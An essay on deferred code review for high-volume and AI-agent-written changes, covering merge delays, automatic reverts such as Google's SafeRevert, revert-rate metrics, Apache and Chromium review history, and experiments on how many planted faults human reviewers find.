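A delay on internal code can still be useful when no reviewer looks at the change, as long as automated checks run in the meantime. For example, a company might run its load tests overnight, or have a second AI model examine the change, and let the change merge only after the results arrive.

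A delay can also give reviewers time to learn from earlier changes from the same source. If a runbook's first ten edits merge while the rest wait, a fault that they all share can show up in those ten. This resembles waiting before adopting a new package release, except that the company's own users are the first exposed to the fault.

The delay has to be long enough for people to learn of faults in earlier changes. If a fault in the first ten changes takes five days to notice on average, with the same chance each day, the chance that someone has noticed it is 18% after one day, 45% after three and 75% after seven. Waiting a few days works well for new package versions because other people often catch malicious ones within hours. The shop's customer took a week to complain about the wrong total, so a one-day delay on similar edits would have ended well before the complaint.

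A company can also delay the release instead of the merge, and have its own staff use the new version first. Staff who place real orders might notice the gift-card fault without reading any code. But the faulty change would already be in the codebase, so engineers would have to revert it instead of rejecting it.

### What a count of rejections would show

Meta hasn't published the number of changes that people reject during the window, and the accounts from Vercel, Intercom, Assembled, Rewind and Cloudflare don't include it either. The number would be useful but hard to interpret alone. If people reject 11 of 10,000 changes, perhaps 100 were faulty and the window stopped 11% of them, as in the starting example, or perhaps only 11 were faulty and reviewers caught them all. A high count would be ambiguous too, because people also reject working changes that they dislike or that arrive at a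 bad time.

A low count could make a runbook look safer than it is. Meta requires a runbook to have a low rate of human rejections before its changes can merge automatically. If the calculation includes changes that merged after a delay in which nobody responded, a runbook whose changes nobody opens will have a very low rejection rate. Counting only the changes that someone opened would avoid this.

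Meta probably has the data to do that. Its review tool measures how long reviewers spend looking at each change, so the company could report the share of changes that anyone opened before the window closed. It could also record the reason for each rejection and have experts check a random sample of the changes that merged without objection. Those figures would show whether objections are rare because the changes have few problems or because people aren't looking at them.

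A company could test this more directly by putting 100 deliberately faulty changes through the window, with merging blocked, and counting how many its reviewers reject. This would measure the combined probability that a reviewer opens a change, sees the fault and acts on it, without estimating each step separately. If reviewers rejected 11 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 6% to 19%, which is precise enough to distinguish a window that stops most faults from one that stops few.

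## What can a revert undo, and what can it not?

A company has to undo a faulty change that nobody stopped before the merge. The online shop could undo its basket fix in three ways.

| Action | What it changes | Effect at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off a feature flag | One feature of the running program | Stops the wrong totals within seconds, but only if someone put the new calculation behind a flag |
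| Rollback | The version of the program that is running | Stops the wrong totals, but also removes every other improvement released since the earlier version |
| Revert | The codebase, and the running program from the next release | Removes the wrong totals, but brings back the empty-basket crash |

Engineers at Google call a revert a "rollback" and can create one with a single command, according to jmmv.dev's *dont rollback rollbacks* (2018). Their standard response to a problem was "rollback first, ask questions later", which gets everyone else back to work quickly and lets the change's author look for the cause once the fault is gone.

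### How an automatic revert works

Software can follow the same rule without waiting for an engineer. Google merges changes too quickly to run every test on each one beforehand, so it runs many tests after the merge, in cycles, as its servers become free. Henderson, Kondareddy and colleagues (2024), in *SafeRevert*, explain how a test that starts failing can lead to an automatic revert:

1. Software lists the suspects, which are the changes merged since the test last passed that could have affected it.
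2. It reruns the test on versions in between to find the culprit. Each reliable result halves the list, so 100 suspects need about seven runs. Some tests are flaky, meaning that they sometimes fail at random, so Google's search repeats runs until one suspect is more than 99.99% likely to be responsible or the original failure looks like a fluke.
3. Another program checks whether the evidence against that change is strong enough to act on.
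4. If it is, software merges a revert, and the author has to repair the change and submit it again.

The paper concentrates on the check because the search is less reliable than it first appears. When Google rechecked a random sample of results, the search had been right for 99.54% of failing tests, but only 77.37% of the changes it blamed were at fault. These figures can both be true because one faulty change often breaks many tests. Suppose 100 faulty changes break 64 tests each. The search then runs 6,400 times and blames the wrong change about 29 times (6,400 × 0.0046). If it blames a different wrong change each time, it has blamed 129 changes in total, of which 100 (78%) are at fault.

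Reverting every blamed change would have wrongly removed roughly 20 to 130 changes a day. The changes' authors would then have had to debug other teams' tests, starting from misleading evidence. Changes to core libraries are especially likely to be wrongly blamed because they affect so many tests, and some library authors opted out of earlier automatic systems for this reason. An inaccurate system can therefore end up not covering the changes whose faults would spread furthest.

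Google's existing safeguard reverted a change only if at least ten failing tests pointed to it. SafeRevert uses a model based on more evidence, such as the size of the change, the number of suspects and how often the tests have failed at random in the past. The history of random failures helped most. Henderson and colleagues compared the two methods on about two weeks of historical data.

| | Ten-test rule | SafeRevert |
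|---|---|---|
| Share of confirmed culprits reverted | 26.3% | 55.7% |
| Correct reverts | 860 | 1,823 |
| Innocent changes, as a share of all reverts | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Innocent changes reverted per day | 0.86 | 0.6 |

SafeRevert did better on every measure, though it would still have left 44% of the culprits for engineers to handle. Google was still building the production system when the paper appeared, so these figures don't come from live reverts.

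Henderson and colleagues call a revert safe if the change it undoes is more than 99% likely to have caused the test failure. That standard doesn't cover whether later code depends on the change or whether it has already altered customers' data. The process also starts only when a test fails, and no test covered the shop's combination of a gift card and a discount.

Other systems respond to different warning signs. *Red Tide Revert* (Newman, 2024) describes one at Automattic, a web publishing company, that analyses error logs from the live service to find the change that caused the errors. This could catch faults that every test misses, provided they produce errors.

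Newer systems use language models to repair a fault instead of reverting the whole change, which could preserve the shop's crash fix. *LogSage* (2025) describes a system that diagnoses failed builds and tests and can attempt a repair. It ran more than 1.07 million times over a year at a large technology company, with precision above 88%. Diagnosing a failure is a different task from choosing a change to revert, but a system wrong 12% of the time would fall far short of Google's standard for unattended reverts. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, treats reverting as the simplest response to a breakage, one that restores the build but leaves the underlying problem unsolved.

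### Why reverts get harder with time and volume

An engineer at the online art marketplace Artsy found that a revert was painless as long as nobody had merged conflicting work in the meantime (*Git Reverts*, 2017). Conflicts become more likely as more changes merge. Suppose each later change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of editing or relying on the lines being reverted. In a codebase with 400 changes a week, the chance that at least one does so within a week is 33% (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰). If AI agents triple the number of changes, it rises to 70%. A company that merges changes three times as fast therefore has about a third as long to revert one easily.

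Version control software warns engineers when two changes edit the same lines, but not when one relies on another's behaviour. Suppose a colleague at the shop adds loyalty points a few days after the basket fix, and the new code uses the total of every basket, including empty ones. Reverting the fix would cause no conflict, but the loyalty feature would start to crash. The revert creates a combination of code that nobody has run before, so it needs testing like any other change, though engineers are usually in a hurry when they revert.

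Releasing many changes also makes it harder to find the one that caused a problem. When a test fails, Google can rerun it on older versions of the code to find the change that broke it, but there is no such test for a drop in sales. If a shop released 60 changes on the day its sales fell, its engineers can either investigate them one by one or roll back all 60 and risk removing a security fix.

Even a successful revert can make it harder to merge the same change again later. The Artsy engineer reverted a change to repair its tests, then tried to merge it again from the original branch. Git, the version control system, treated the revert as the current state of the code, so merging again did not by itself restore the original edits.

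Engineers can plan ahead to make a change easier to undo. Cash App's *Reverting Commits in Client Apps* recommends explaining a change's context in its description, and finishing a new feature with one small change that engineers can revert to disable the feature. Rootly, which sells incident management software, requires every pull request to describe how to undo it safely, including any data repairs, according to InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics*.

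Rootly has also stopped requiring small changes, because its agents produce complete features and did worse when engineers made them split the work. Reverting a complete feature removes far more at once. The company relies on feature flags instead. It merges a significant feature switched off, then turns it on for its own team, a handful of customers, 10% of customers and finally everyone. This avoids many difficult reverts, but switching off a flag can't undo a database change that the flag doesn't control.

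### What remains after a revert

Reverting the shop's change corrects the totals on new orders. The past week's wrong totals remain in the order records and on customers' card statements, so someone has to find the affected orders and refund the difference.

Deleted data can be impossible to recover. Rootly's engineers give the example of an AI-written change that drops a database column while a background job is still using it. A revert may recreate the column, but it will be empty. The contents have to come from a backup, which lacks anything entered since it was made.

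Data that a system never recorded can also be lost for good. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) discusses a nine-month gap in the data reaching one of Microsoft's security products. Microsoft deployed a fix on 30 November 2025, but by then it was too late to give customers a timely warning about any attack the previous summer. The article argues that either the data pipeline lacked adequate monitoring or nobody acted on what the monitoring showed.

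A revert also can't remove a leaked secret, because in Git it adds a new change and keeps the old one in the history. A password that someone merged by mistake stays readable to anyone with access to the codebase. Deleting it from the history doesn't remove copies that other people have made, so the owner has to replace the password. GitHub replaced a private key for its own service in March 2023, after the key appeared briefly in a public repository.

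A published package also spreads beyond its owner's control. npm removed the malicious package versions of September 2025 after about two hours, which prevented new downloads but couldn't clean the computers that had already installed them. Similarly, if an ordinary fault in a new version breaks other people's programs, those people have to switch versions or adapt their own code. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* covers three studies that use language models to adapt such code.

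A company also cannot give people back the time they lose in an outage. In November 2026, a Microsoft 365 outage left the UK's National Health Service without email and Teams for a day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*.

### The fault that Microsoft shipped in July

That outage began on 12 November and lasted almost 24 hours. It affected 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a change to the Windows servers that direct traffic to many Microsoft 365 services. Microsoft released the change gradually over several weeks, starting in July, and then ran it worldwide for more than three months without noticing a problem.

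The change contained a fault that appeared only under certain loads. Tasks inside a Windows process competed for the same resource until the server ran out of memory and processing power. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer cores.

On the day of the outage, Teams traffic had moved onto the same servers, nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service, and demand in the United States was at its peak. As servers stopped responding, software sent their traffic to healthy ones, which failed in turn. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

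A Microsoft monitor picked up connection problems at 16:03 UTC, 17 minutes before the official start of the outage. But the company's usual tools, including rollback and feature flags, "were unable to quickly revert the change", because the fault was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour, then take groups of servers out of service to install it. Servers that came back online failed again under the waiting traffic.

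Microsoft's final report, *Post Incident Report* (2026), also attributes the disruption to a latent Windows defect. It attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance, whereas the preliminary report cited an unrelated issue from the day before. According to the final report, traffic and capacity were within normal limits and would not have caused a disruption without the defect.

Microsoft said on 13 November that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central. The case is therefore evidence about dormant faults in general, not about the quality of AI-written code.

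A canary release can catch an obvious fault early. If a faulty canary makes 1% of all requests fail, as in Google's example, a service that handles 1,000 requests a second has 3,000 failures in five minutes, which is plenty for software to detect the problem. Most servers are still running the old version at that point, so recovery is simple. Microsoft's change, however, behaved normally throughout its gradual release, and by November it was running everywhere.

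The time it takes to notice a fault often matters more than the speed of the revert. If a fault affects orders that combine a gift card with a discount, and five customers a day place one, the shop gets 35 orders wrong in the week before someone complains. Reverting in ten minutes instead of a day would spare about five customers, but noticing the fault after one day instead of seven would spare 30.

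### What a revert rate measures

The revert rate is the share of merged changes that engineers later revert. Meta, Vercel and others use it as evidence that automatic approval is safe, but it depends on engineers' habits as well as code quality.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 changes are faulty. Nobody notices 10 of them, and engineers correct 14 with later changes and revert the other 6. They also revert 2 sound changes as a precaution during an incident. The revert rate is 0.8%, although 3% of the changes are faulty. A company with identical code but a strict policy of reverting first might revert all 20 of the faulty changes it noticed and 6 sound ones, for a rate of 2.6%. Its rate would be higher because it recovers faster, even though its code is no worse.

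Reverts are also hard to count. LLVM's *revert checker*, a script for a large open-source compiler project, searches the history for standard phrases such as "This reverts commit". By the estimate in a comment in the script, this can catch something like 80% of reverts. Swarmia's *automatic change failure detection*, the guide to a commercial tool, describes a similar search through merge messages, branch names and descriptions. An engineer who restores the old lines by hand may leave none of these traces. Microsoft's repair in November was a newly written update, so this kind of count could miss the change that caused a worldwide outage.

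The measure is most useful within one team, while the team's habits and tools stay the same. A sudden rise is then a good reason to investigate.

### What happens to agent-written code after the merge

There appears to be no published count of how often engineers revert agent-written changes, apart from company figures such as Intercom's. Researchers have instead measured how often a later change fixes them and how long their lines survive.

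Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, examined merged pull requests from five coding agents in popular open-source projects. They looked for later fixes that edited at least one of the same files, then used a language model, checked against human judgements, to decide whether each fix corrected the original change. Of the 4,505 agent pull requests they could follow for 30 days, 203 (4.5%) needed such a fix. Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week.

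Over a shorter period that covered both agents and people, 3.68% of agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones needed a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Agents and people may have done different kinds of work. The pull requests date from late 2024 to mid-2025, so newer agents may do better.

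More fixes don't necessarily mean more faults. The agent that wrote the original change also opened 69.6% of the fixes. Asking an agent for a correction takes little effort, so developers may fix small problems in its work that they would have tolerated in a colleague's. The count can also miss faults, because the 30-day limit excludes any that take longer to notice, as Microsoft's did.

The study also found little that predicts which changes will need a fix. The signals it examined at the time of merge were almost the same in both groups. One exception was the number of commits in a pull request. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Many commits may mean that the agent struggled with the task or that the task was large.

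Survival studies measure how long a line stays in the codebase before someone modifies it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects to test whether agent-written code is disposable. With each pull request weighted equally, agents' lines had a hazard ratio of 0.83, meaning that at any given time an unmodified agent line was about 17% less likely to be modified than a human one.

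*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) investigates why other researchers reached different answers. It cites Popescu and colleagues, who found that human lines lasted longer than those of every agent studied, and Xia and Miller, who found no significant difference in overall survival but more corrections to agents' code. It then analyses one set of code in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to follow a line when it moves and whether to count each line or each pull request.

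For agents that work under human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, these choices changed the size of the effect but almost never its direction. The agents' code tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, the result depended on the method. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code was modified sooner than human code when they treated every line as independent. Only 3 found this when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, which is no more than would be expected by chance. The correction makes sense because one reorganisation can modify thousands of lines at once, and counting each as a separate sign of poor quality would be misleading.

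Rahman and colleagues also found that Xia and Miller's result about corrections depended on how the software classified the purpose of each edit. The evidence on survival therefore doesn't firmly support the idea that developers soon discard agents' code, but it can't establish that the code is correct. Developers often modify good code to extend it, and a faulty line can survive for months because nobody has noticed the fault.

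## Does review after merge happen, and does it find what earlier review would?

Deferred review can catch faulty lines that tests and users miss, but only if a person reads the merged change. The best-documented cases are open-source projects that were reviewing code after the merge more than twenty years ago. People wrote all of that code, and they produced much less of it than AI agents do now.

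### What Apache's records show

The developers of the Apache web server committed changes directly to a shared codebase, so committing a change also merged it. *Commit-then-Review 1998*, a slide on their move to deferred review, lists the problems they hoped to solve: the main developers' time was fragmented, reviews didn't coincide with the hours people worked, and contributions were unbalanced. Under the new process, colleagues would review merged changes from the logs.

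The Apache HTTP Server Project's guidelines set limits on this freedom. Only committers can merge, and the project usually invites people to become committers after more than six months of steady contributions. Committers may merge a patch before review if they are highly confident in it. They must first discuss doubtful changes, new features and large overhauls, and they need consensus before changing an older version that the project still maintains. If a voting member vetoes a merged change, its author must fix the problem at once or reverse the change.

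Rigby, German and Storey compared Apache's reviews before and after merge in *Open source software peer review practices* (2008), and judged the project's reviewing efficient and effective. Rigby, German and colleagues extended the work to five more projects in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (2014). Of about 32,000 commits to the Apache server between 1996 and 2005, 8% drew at least one reply. The share was also 8% at Subversion, a version control system; 6% at FreeBSD, an operating system; and 3% at KDE, a family of desktop programs, some of which probably didn't use deferred review.

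It is hard to tell from these figures how much review took place. Developers on these projects were expected to comment only when they had something to add, so a reader who found nothing wrong left no record. If 100 commits drew eight replies, colleagues may have read all 100 and seen a problem in eight, or they may have read only 20 and seen a problem in eight of those. In the second case, the 80 unread commits might contain another 32 problems, assuming the same rate.

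Rigby and colleagues found that months with more commits also had more deferred reviews at Apache, Subversion and FreeBSD, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.82. This is some evidence that reviewers kept up. One Apache developer had feared that the process would turn into "commit-then-whatever", and if that had happened, the correlation should have been weaker. But the correlation doesn't show that reviewers covered every commit, because the same pattern would appear if they always read a fifth of them.

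The table compares the median review before and after merge. Each range runs from the lowest project to the highest, across six projects for review before merge and four for review after it.

| | Review before merge | Review after merge |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first reply | 2.3 to 6.5 hours | 1.9 to 4.0 hours |
| Length of the whole discussion | 23 to 46 hours | 5.6 to 19.4 hours |
| Reviewers who replied | 2 in most projects | 1 |
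| Issues raised | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Lines changed | 11 to 32 | 12 to 35 |
| Author's time with the project | 275 to 564 days | 558 to 1,269 days |

Replies to merged changes usually came quickly, with only 2% to 3% of first replies arriving more than a week after the merge. A change that had no reply after a week was therefore very unlikely to get one later.

Reviewers raised fewer issues after the merge. Rigby and colleagues estimate that a deferred review at Apache raised 26% fewer issues than a review before merge, and that the shortfall at the other three projects ranged from 23% to 37%. These estimates adjust for the size of the change, the number of reviewers, and the experience of authors and reviewers. The unadjusted gap is probably larger, because deferred reviews usually had one reviewer instead of two, and doubling the number of reviewers was associated with 46% more issues.

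The researchers counted an issue wherever a reviewer interrupted the quoted code with a comment, so the count includes questions and misunderstandings as well as faults. Authors were also supposed to merge only the changes they felt sure of, so there should have been less to find. The researchers could adjust for an author's experience but not for their confidence in a particular change. InfoQ's *A case study of Apache peer/code review processes* (2007) quotes Apache's glossary, which says the policy "may permit more bugs through" because review isn't mandatory. The figures are consistent with that warning but can't confirm it, because nobody knows how many faults the unanswered commits contained.

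Apache also separated merging from release, a safeguard that many companies lack. Before each public release, the project tested the new version and voted on it. Approval required a majority and at least three votes in favour. A vetoed change couldn't go into a release until the objector withdrew the veto. A reviewer who replied four hours after a merge was therefore usually still in time to comment before the public release. At a company that deploys merged code within the hour, customers would already be using the code by then.

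### Why Chromium stopped

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, used deferred review as an exception. An author could mark a change "TBR", for "to be reviewed", name a reviewer and merge at once. The project allowed this mainly for clean reverts of recent changes, identical re-merges of reverted changes, documentation, and mechanical edits whose central part a qualified person had already approved. Under the project's former rules, reviewers were still supposed to read the change, and authors had to address any comments in a follow-up. Chromium also told developers that an urgent change or a slow reviewer was not a valid reason to use the mark.

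Developers used it more loosely than that. Abd-El-Malek (2013), in *PSA*, reminded colleagues that it wasn't for simple changes that seemed to need no review, or for times when a reviewer was away. In the replies, one code owner wrote that the marked changes he received were most often ones their authors considered trivial. Another developer often found changes marked for his review that he had never been emailed about. A third had seen such changes break the build. On the other side, someone complained about waiting four or five days for an owner to review fewer than ten lines.

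Large mechanical edits caused a different problem, because an engineer who renamed a widely used function had to name the owners of every affected directory as reviewers, which could mean 50 people. Charette (2018), in *Changing policy for TBR of mechanical changes*, called this pointless, because the owners had almost no say in the change and the notices were noise to them. He had been naming only the person who had already approved the central edit. Another engineer objected that this would make it look as if someone still had to review the change, and a third replied that the records were probably already full of such "fake" marks. Charette didn't think any project tool counted the marks or acted on them, apart from the checks before merge. If he was right, nobody was tracking whether the promised reviews took place.

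Chromium ended the practice in stages. Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and OWNERS* describes a service, planned in late 2020, that would automatically file a bug report for every change approved only by its author. On 24 March 2021, the review tool began to refuse such changes. *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS* gives the reason as the integrity of Chrome's source code and of the programs built from it. This is a security argument, because if one person can merge code alone, so can anyone who steals that person's login. Chromium gives no count of faults that deferred review missed, so its decision is weak evidence about how well late reviewers find ordinary mistakes.

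Other evidence from Chrome doesn't settle that either. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) examined Chrome and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. Parts of the code with more changes approved only by their author also had more past defects, but the study found no direct relation between any of its review measures and defects reported after release. It measured whole directories, which can hide the effect of review on a single change.

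Chromium replaced deferred review with a mix of automatic approval and stricter human approval before merge. A program called Rubber Stamper approves clean reverts, clean copies of recent changes to release branches, and certain harmless file types. It can't give an owner's approval as well, because then anyone could revert a security fix without involving another person. Large mechanical edits don't need approval from individual owners once the project has approved the plan, but a second person must still accept each change. Documentation now needs review before merge, because senior leaders decided the gain in quality was worth the delay. A few people can still bypass the tool in an emergency.

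The project later closed another gap by requiring a new approval when authors add or remove files after approval (Clinton 2022, *PSA*). Previously, an author could get one set of files approved and merge another.

### How LLVM makes authors respond

The LLVM compiler project still uses and encourages deferred review. Its older rules called for review before merge for major changes, but let developers merge smaller changes, or changes to components they owned, before review. Under the policy released with a more recent version of LLVM, developers should get a review first if there is any uncertainty. FreeBSD similarly requires prior review only for "nontrivial" changes, which leaves its committers to decide what counts as trivial.

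LLVM also addresses authors' lack of incentive to answer criticism of code that has already merged. Its policy requires them to respond promptly to comments after the merge, and the project may revert the change if they don't. The threat of a revert gives authors nearly as much reason to reply as they had before the merge.

This doesn't help when a reviewer decides not to comment. James (2019), in *High-Level Code-Review Documentation Update*, wrote on the project's mailing list that the bar for suggestions sometimes felt higher after a merge, so he might not make some of his comments. This is one developer's impression, but it would help explain why Rigby and colleagues counted fewer issues in deferred reviews.

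### Why the same reviewer may do less after the merge

Acting on a reviewer's comment takes more work once a change has merged. An author can fix a confusing name before the merge by editing the open draft, but fixing it afterwards requires a new change with its own description, test run and perhaps review. A reasonable reviewer will therefore let small problems go, and may also hesitate to pursue a suspicion that would take an hour to confirm.

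The author has probably also moved on. An engineer who wrote the basket fix this morning can say at once whether it was meant to affect gift cards, but two weeks later they have to reconstruct what they were thinking. Because the review doesn't hold up any other work, people tend to put it off in favor of work that has a deadline.

Late reviewers may also find less because other people have already found the obvious faults. Suppose ten changes are faulty and a careful reviewer would catch four of them before the merge. If alarms and customers expose half of all the faults in the first two weeks, they will probably expose about two of those four. An equally skilled reviewer who starts after that can find only the other two, and the faults exposed earlier will already have affected customers.

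Some of these drawbacks are smaller for agent-written code, because an agent can quickly prepare the follow-up change. But unless its tools save its reasoning, the agent may have no record of why it chose one approach over another, and the first reader of the code may have nobody to ask.

Deferral also helps reviewers because no colleague is waiting, so there is less pressure to approve a change after a glance. Rigby and colleagues cite interviews in which open-source developers said they would rather ignore a patch than rush through it and miss something important. Ignoring a patch before merge stalls the author's work, and 66% of the patches sent to FreeBSD's mailing lists got no response.

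The deferred reviewer can also use evidence that didn't exist before the merge, such as error logs, response times under real load and actual orders. Someone who reviewed the shop's basket fix a week later could compare a few order totals with the items sold. One order with both a gift card and a discount would expose a fault that is easy to miss in twelve lines of code. Few reviewers are likely to do this unless the company asks them to and gives them the data.

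### When it pays to defer

Baum, Kortum and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing pre‐commit reviews and post‐commit reviews using process simulation*, compared reviewing code before and after commit. They used a discrete event simulation, which steps through events such as a developer finishing a task or a reviewer becoming free and adds up their effects, to model certain kinds of agile development, in which teams work in short cycles. They concluded that the better choice depends on a team's circumstances, and that in many situations the difference is too small to matter in practice.

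The conclusion is plausible but rests on little data. One of the modellers explained in a 2016 comment, found in Software Engineering Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Review before or after code commit, which is better?*, that they had no measurements from real projects for a large share of the inputs. They checked the model mainly by presenting it to practitioners, two of whom reviewed it in more detail. With better data, they would probably have analysed it directly instead of building a model.

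A much simpler calculation suggests that the order of merge and review matters less than whether the review happens. Suppose a review takes one day to arrive, 2% of changes are faulty, and a reviewer recognises 40% of the faults. Review therefore catches a fault in 0.8% of changes (0.02 × 0.4). Deferring it puts every change live a day sooner, and leaves the faults that review would have caught live for one day:

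0.008 × 1 = 0.008 faulty days per change

On these numbers, deferring review is better unless a day with a fault does more than 125 times as much harm as a day's delay (1 ÷ 0.008). Many routine changes would fall below that threshold, though a change that could expose customer records might not.

Now suppose that half of the deferred reviews never happen, and that the faults in those changes stay live for 60 days until someone else notices them:

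0.008 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 60) = 0.244 faulty days per change

Deferral is now worthwhile only if a day with a fault in place does less than about four times as much harm as a day's delay (1 ÷ 0.244). Skipping half of the reviews has lowered this threshold by a factor of about 30, even though the reviewers are as quick and skilled as before when they do look.

Developers are open to deferred review but don't want to give up review itself. In the survey for *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, 64% of industry developers and 48% of open-source developers thought reviewing after merge could get code out faster. In the industry group, 46% thought it could improve job satisfaction, compared with 24% of the open-source group. But more than 90% of each group considered the review process valuable. All of the open-source developers and 82% of those in industry were unwilling to compromise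 on security for speed.

The survey had only 75 respondents, who volunteered through social media, mailing lists and personal contacts in autumn 2022, before coding agents were in wide use. It measured what developers expected from deferred review, not what happened when they tried it. Their answers do suggest that a company would meet less resistance if it presented deferral as a change in timing and could show that the reviews still happened.

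### Do Apache's conditions hold for AI-written changes?

Deferred review at Apache relied on trusted authors, small changes and colleagues who followed what merged. High-volume AI output can partly meet the first two conditions. At Meta, a runbook with a clean 60-day record earns some trust, much as an Apache developer did over six months of contributions. But Apache also trusted its committers to recognise a doubtful change and ask for discussion before merging it. An agent that is confidently wrong won't flag its change for discussion, so Meta has to rely on its risk score and AI reviewer to identify doubtful cases.

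The typical deferred review at Apache and the other projects covered 12 to 35 lines, and a company can limit its agents' changes to a similar size. At many companies, though, changes are getting larger. The amount of code per human-submitted change at Meta has roughly doubled, and Rootly's agents now submit complete features.

The biggest difference is the supply of readers. Apache's version control system emailed every merged change to a mailing list, and the core developers were expected to review them all. That was feasible because there were only about nine commits a day (32,000 over 9.8 years). One person spending five minutes on each could read them in 45 minutes. RACER, Meta's coding agent, was merging about 430 changes a day, which would take one person 36 hours to read at the same pace. If Meta divided those changes among 50 teams, each would have about nine a day, as Apache did.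 But the teams would also have to read their colleagues' changes, and they might care less about an agent's routine cleanup than Apache's volunteers did about their web server.

Even at Apache, a few people did much of the deferred review. In a typical month, 16 people took part in 18 deferred reviews, and the most active reviewers took part in about 13 each. A team that depends on one conscientious reviewer can lose most of its deferred review when that person goes on holiday.

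A company that defers review should therefore measure its completion rate, the share of merged changes that someone has read within a set time. Meta's revert and incident rates don't measure how many deferred reviews its reviewers completed. In Phabricator, a company could begin by counting the changes still marked "Not Audited" after a week, since the open-source record suggests that few reviewers will start after that.

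The company could also stop an automated source from merging anything new while, say, 20 of its merged changes remain unread. This would work like Dependabot's limit on open pull requests, but it would count merged changes instead. Below the limit, changes could still go out without waiting for a reviewer. At the limit, the source's next change would be held up, which would give someone a reason to read the backlog.

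## How many faults does a human reviewer find?

Someone who does read a merged change may still miss its faults. Detection rates are hard to measure on real code because nobody knows how many faults it contains, so researchers plant faults in code, ask developers to review it, and count how many they report. In these experiments, developers found about half of the ordinary faults. For security flaws, the share ranged from 3% to about two thirds, depending mostly on how familiar the flaw was and whether anyone had told the reviewers to look for it.

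### Planted faults in human-written code

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' holidays. Of these people, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Every version contained an ordinary bug (a special case that the code handled wrongly) and one of two security flaws. For 80 people, the flaw was SQL injection, a textbook flaw in which an attacker slips database commands into an input. The other 66 had code that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. The participants didn't know the study was about security.

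In a second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether instructions help reviewers find faults. The 150 participants reviewed a 160-line code change that registered users on a website. The code wrote private data to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The researchers gave one group no special instructions and told another to look for security problems.

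| Planted fault | Instructions | Reviewers | Found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | None | 146 | 52% |
| SQL injection | None | 80 | 65% |
| Unchecked number | None | 66 | 21% |
| Private data in a log | None | 33 | 3% |
| Private data in a log | Look for security problems | 41 | 46% |
| Outdated password protection | None | 33 | 21% |
| Outdated password protection | Look for security problems | 41 | 61% |

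The SQL injection and the unchecked number both arise because the code accepts user input without checking it. Many developers recognise an SQL injection on sight, but they have to work out what a negative number would do. The paper describes the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the detection rate was about three times as high. The online shop's gift-card fault is more like the unchecked number, because nothing about the code looks wrong until someone thinks of the right combination.

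After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and asked those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. So some reviewers had the knowledge but needed a reminder to think about security. The other 60 still didn't find the flaw after being told that there was one.

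In the 2022 results, a simple instruction made a large difference. If 3% of reviewers notice the data in the log, it takes about 75 of them to have a 90% chance that at least one does. At 46%, the rate with the instruction, four are enough (1 − 0.54⁴ ≈ 0.91). The figure of 75 is very rough because the 3% is one person out of 33, but the gap between the two rates is too large to be luck. Two other groups had a checklist as well as the instruction, either a general one with 22 questions or one with seven questions chosen to suit the change. Neither did significantly better than the group with the instruction alone.

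The instruction may make reviewers miss ordinary bugs while they concentrate on security. This experiment couldn't detect that effect because the researchers planted no ordinary bugs in the second change.

In an earlier experiment, from 2013, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, but even a developer with a 50% chance of spotting each one would do so less than 1% of the time (0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008). Experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. In the 2021 experiment, reviewing code often and thinking about vulnerabilities while writing it helped developers find them.

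Reviewers at work might do better or worse than these volunteers. They know their own codebase, which should help. But the volunteers had only one short change to read, and Braz and colleagues excluded people who skipped or skimmed the review, whereas a company's reviewers will include some who hurry.

### Reading with an AI reviewer's comments

Many human reviewers now start with an AI reviewer's comments. They risk automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A reviewer may accept a wrong comment or stop looking for faults that the machine didn't flag.

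Few experiments have measured how many faults human reviewers find. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) examined 139 papers and found that researchers had mostly evaluated review tools without human subjects. The most informative exception since then is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), in which 29 developers with professional experience reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had put 48 issues into these programs. Most were problems such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and at most about a third were functional bugs.

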